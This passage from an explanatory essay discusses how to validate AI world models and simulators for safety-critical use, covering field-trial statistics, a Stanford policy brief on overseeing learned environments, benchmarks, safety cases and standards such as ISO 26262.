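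The trials must also be independent and resemble later use. If the company runs 100 dinners in each of 30 kitchens, and the main danger is an unusual worktop, it has tested only 30 worktops. With no failures, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of kitchens have a dangerous worktop. Conditions can also change after the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them.

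### Oversight of the learned environment

In their July 2026 policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators need to examine the simulated world itself. Rules for language models have mostly dealt with what a system generates, and rules for agents with what a system may do. A world model also raises the question of whether the learned environment matches reality closely enough for its intended use. An error in that environment affects every system trained in it, every certificate that relies on it and every decision based on it.

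The argument for overseeing simulators separately seems strong. If ten companies train robots in the same simulator, and it makes wet glass less slippery than it really is, all ten can follow the rules on content and permissions and still sell robots that drop glasses. One inspection of the simulator could reveal the fault for all ten companies, though inspecting the robots one at a time might also reveal it eventually.

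Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Their brief bases this conclusion on a review of benchmarks and reports no new tests. Early benchmarks such as VBench measure how good a video looks and how well it matches the request. Newer ones, including VideoPhy and WorldModelBench, examine physical plausibility, but a model with poor physical reasoning can still score well on them. *WorldOracle*, which came out three months after the brief, is closer to what a regulator needs because it compares predictions with real recordings, but it covers only four tasks.

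The brief's main recommendations for safety are:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology should develop shared evaluation methods, while the agencies for each sector define operating conditions and reporting rules. Until those methods mature, regulators should keep requiring rigorous field tests.
- Independent evaluators should choose the test conditions as well as run the tests. A city buying a self-driving shuttle may otherwise depend on the manufacturer's own simulator, and be unable to tell a robust vehicle from one that does well only in conditions the manufacturer selected.
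- Systems should keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, what state they inferred and what they did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.
- Safeguards should depend on how people use a model, because the boundaries between renderers, simulators and planners are blurring.

Zhang and colleagues also want public funding for shared robot data and simulation environments, since a few companies could otherwise control both. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs. The institute says funders don't determine its findings. These ties are a reason to examine the case for subsidies carefully, but they hardly weaken the conclusion about benchmarks, because it is unflattering to companies that sell world models.

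The brief says policy must define how much real-world validation a system needs, but it doesn't propose an amount. A regulator could use the trial calculation to set one.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the brief into principles for companies that deploy such systems. It makes the deployer responsible for showing that the environment is valid for its intended use before anyone trusts the system. It also adds the model and simulator versions to the accident record, which is useful because an update to either could invalidate an earlier proof. However, the principles are voluntary and don't specify how much evidence is enough.

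### Safety cases and existing standards

Engineers usually combine such evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, written for the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, explains why an accurate world model doesn't supply one. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case has to establish how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, which requires knowledge of causes.

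The same problem can arise in the kitchen. If the people in the training recordings always slowed down for wet glasses, few of the glasses will have slipped. A model trained on the recordings might associate wet glasses with safe lifts and predict that the robot can lift one quickly. Its forecasts would be accurate for robots that moved as carefully as the people did.

Zou also warns that the parts of a safety case can rest on different assumptions. The planner might assume friction of at least 0.3, while the developer tested the robot only in a simulator where friction never fell below 0.5. Each part could pass its own checks, yet nobody would have tested the robot between 0.3 and 0.5. York proposes a *structural causal world model* as a remedy, which Zou announces but doesn't yet describe.

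Existing standards help only partly. Dalrymple and colleagues mention IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. Both sort systems into levels by how much risk they must control, and require stricter engineering at higher levels. A carmaker could use ISO 26262 to decide how rigorous its evidence about a braking system should be. But both standards predate today's learned world models, and Zhang and colleagues find no settled standard for evaluating such models. A certificate under either standard therefore shouldn't count as proof that a simulated wet road is as slippery as a real one.
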